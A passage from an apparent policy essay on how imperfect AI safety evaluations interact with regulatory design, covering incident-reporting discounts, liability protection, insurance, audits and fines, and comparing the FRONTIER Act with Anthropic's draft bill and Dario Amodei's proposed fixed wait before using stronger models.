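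The third experiment concerned fairness between two groups. The rule allowed the shares receiving a favourable prediction to differ by up to 60 percentage points, but the regulator used a cautious measure that overstated the difference. When the true difference was 50 points, the measure averaged 58. Providers began to take part only once the true difference fell to about 45 points, so the scheme protected the public by keeping out some providers that met the rule.

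The theorem assumes that companies know how their models will perform and care only about average profit. It shows which rules can't work perfectly even under those assumptions, but a rule that satisfies the condition may still fail with real companies.

### Discounts for reporting and protection after a clear result

Developers often learn of a problem before anyone else does. In the earlier example of incidents during testing, better isolation cost €20 million and cut the chance of an incident from 30% to 5%, so the company would buy it only if it expected a penalty of at least €80 million per incident. If a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming to light, a €400 million penalty for concealment also costs the company €80 million on average. A regulator can therefore charge slightly under €80 million for a reported incident and €400 million for a concealed one. Companies then have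 a reason to report incidents and almost as much reason as before to prevent them.

Complete forgiveness would remove that reason, and even a partial discount gives companies no incentive to search their records, since a company that never searches also faces an average penalty of €80 million and saves the cost of searching. Regulators would need to combine the discount with a duty to search. They should also not penalize developers for reporting a suspicion that proves unfounded, or developers will wait until they are certain before reporting.

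The FRONTIER Act would also make reporting less risky for developers by keeping reports confidential. Developers would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident. However, state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and a company's lawyers may worry about how those officials would use them.

Protecting developers from liability when their models pass a test weakens their incentive to make dangerous models safe. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing €1 billion of harm. A developer that would have to pay for that harm will spend up to €100 million to make the model safe. If the law protects every developer whose model passes the fairly good test, which misses 30% of dangerous models, the developer will spend only up to €70 million. With the poor test, which misses half of them, it will spend only up to €50 million.

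Supporters of such protection can argue that safe developers also fear being sued by mistake. Suppose a safe model has a 1% chance of being involved in an incident of the same size, and courts wrongly blame its developer in 30% of those cases. The developer's expected cost is then €3 million. Protection after the fairly good test would save the developer €2.7 million of that, but it would take €30 million off the incentive to make a dangerous model safe. The balance could be different for a small company that one mistaken judgment would bankrupt. Even then, the law could let the developer use the clear result as evidence of care without making it a complete defence.

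Anthropic similarly wrote in June that complying with federal rules should not give developers immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. The FRONTIER Act instead protects licensed evaluators. People harmed by a model could sue them only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

Under the bill, an evaluator could still lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. That gives evaluators a reason to recommend too many repairs, because there is no matching penalty for false alarms. But developers choose and pay their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to recommend too few, and nobody knows which pressure would be stronger.

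### Liability after harm and the limits of a company's assets

A court that acts only after harm occurs doesn't have to predict it, so the error rates of evaluations matter less. The court still has to decide whether the model caused the harm, which may be hard if an attacker used several models.

The larger problem is that a developer cannot pay more than it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs €100 billion, and its developer has €2 billion in assets, the expected harm is €1 billion but the developer expects to pay only €20 million.

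Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap. If the developer had to buy €10 billion of cover beyond its own assets, its expected cost would rise to about €120 million. But an insurer would want to know how dangerous the model was before setting a premium, and it would probably use the same evaluations as the regulator. The premium would then be too high after a false alarm and too low after a miss.

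### Audits and fines in a competitive market

A sanction on one developer also affects the businesses that build products on its models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. The provider's spending benefits every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the firms to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit.

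If an audit requires more safety from the provider, the firms may cut their own spending, but never by enough to lower overall safety. Fines for accidents also raise investment. Both measures reduce profits, and a rule that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, but taxpayers fund them. Tsoy notes that in another model, by Laufer and colleagues (2025), weak regulation can reduce safety, and attributes the difference partly to how the two models treat costs and competition.

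Tsoy's results cover ordinary mistakes, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, and exclude catastrophic risks. They also assume perfect enforcement, so no audit flags a safe provider. False alarms would lower the threshold at which providers leave the market. Suppose a provider that meets the required standard would earn €30 million. With the fairly good test and a €100 million penalty, it expects to lose €10 million to false alarms and stays. With the poor test and a €300 million penalty, it expects to lose €90 million and leaves, even though it complied.

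This is a strong argument for spending public money on better tests. In the earlier example, where the penalty was lost sales, replacing the poor test with the fairly good one saved up to €80 million per safe model. With ten such releases a year, a government could justify spending up to €800 million a year on the improvement. A better test also improves most of the other designs. For instance, it shortens mistaken suspensions and protects fewer developers of dangerous models from liability.

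Developers benefit from good tests too, so they could share the cost. In its framework, Anthropic suggests using government money or a common industry fund, so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they assess. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, it also proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. But if evaluators all used a single publicly funded test, they would all repeat its errors.

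### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Headlines focused on the bill's threshold for blocking a model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently not be a problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, specifies that the injuries must be serious and the risk foreseeable as well as imminent.

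The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, which resemble those in California's law. The two bills differ mainly in who must act first and who checks the evaluators.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Sources of harm | Several kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
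| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge, after Commerce presents its case |
| Evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays evaluators | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result |

Requiring a judge's approval before suspending a model should produce fewer false alarms and more misses. Suppose the case takes a month and the model stays on sale until the judge decides. With the figures from the earlier example of suspension during an appeal, waiting for the judge is better if the disaster would cost less than about €37 billion. If it would cost €100 billion, a month's delay causes about €225 million of expected harm, while suspending the model for that month costs €83 million.

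The word "imminent" may matter more than the dollar figure. An evaluation can show that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but seldom that anyone is about to build one. If judges demanded evidence of a coming attack, even a perfect capability evaluation would rarely be enough to block a release. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but defines it broadly as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under that definition, officials could argue that releasing a dangerous model is enough to meet the requirement.

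Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. One reason to agree is that under the draft, no other agency or official could suspend a model. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act binds even the President, but it covers only actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have prevented the Fable 5 order, because the Commerce Department's letter cited foreign military intelligence.

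According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of the same danger in June and proposed assigning auditors at random. It had also suggested that the government could restrict a model immediately in an emergency, but that the restriction would end unless a court upheld it within a set period. This would combine quick action with an outside check and seems better than either bill's approach.

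Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill says.

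### Amodei's plan for a fixed wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. A follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation for the leading laboratories. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

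A fixed wait doesn't require anyone to find that a model is dangerous, so a developer can't avoid it by hiding a dangerous ability. But it delays every developer with a much stronger model, including those whose models are safe. If using the model for research is worth €1 billion a year, each wait costs €164 million to €247 million. A test that wrongly triggered the same delay for 10% of safe models would cost the developer of a safe model €16 million to €25 million on average. Whether the fixed wait is worth its higher cost depends on how often tests miss dangers in AI research and how much evaluators would learn in those weeks.

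Measurement errors would also affect decisions about which models are "much stronger". A developer could release several small improvements and argue that none was large enough to trigger the wait. Officials would need to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December report *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that large companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. This concern is reasonable because penalties based on unreliable tests burden small companies more. Lawmakers can reduce that burden by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a licensed evaluator only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A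 wait that applied only to the leading laboratories would give smaller rivals time to catch up, so a company trying to protect its lead would not normally ask for one.
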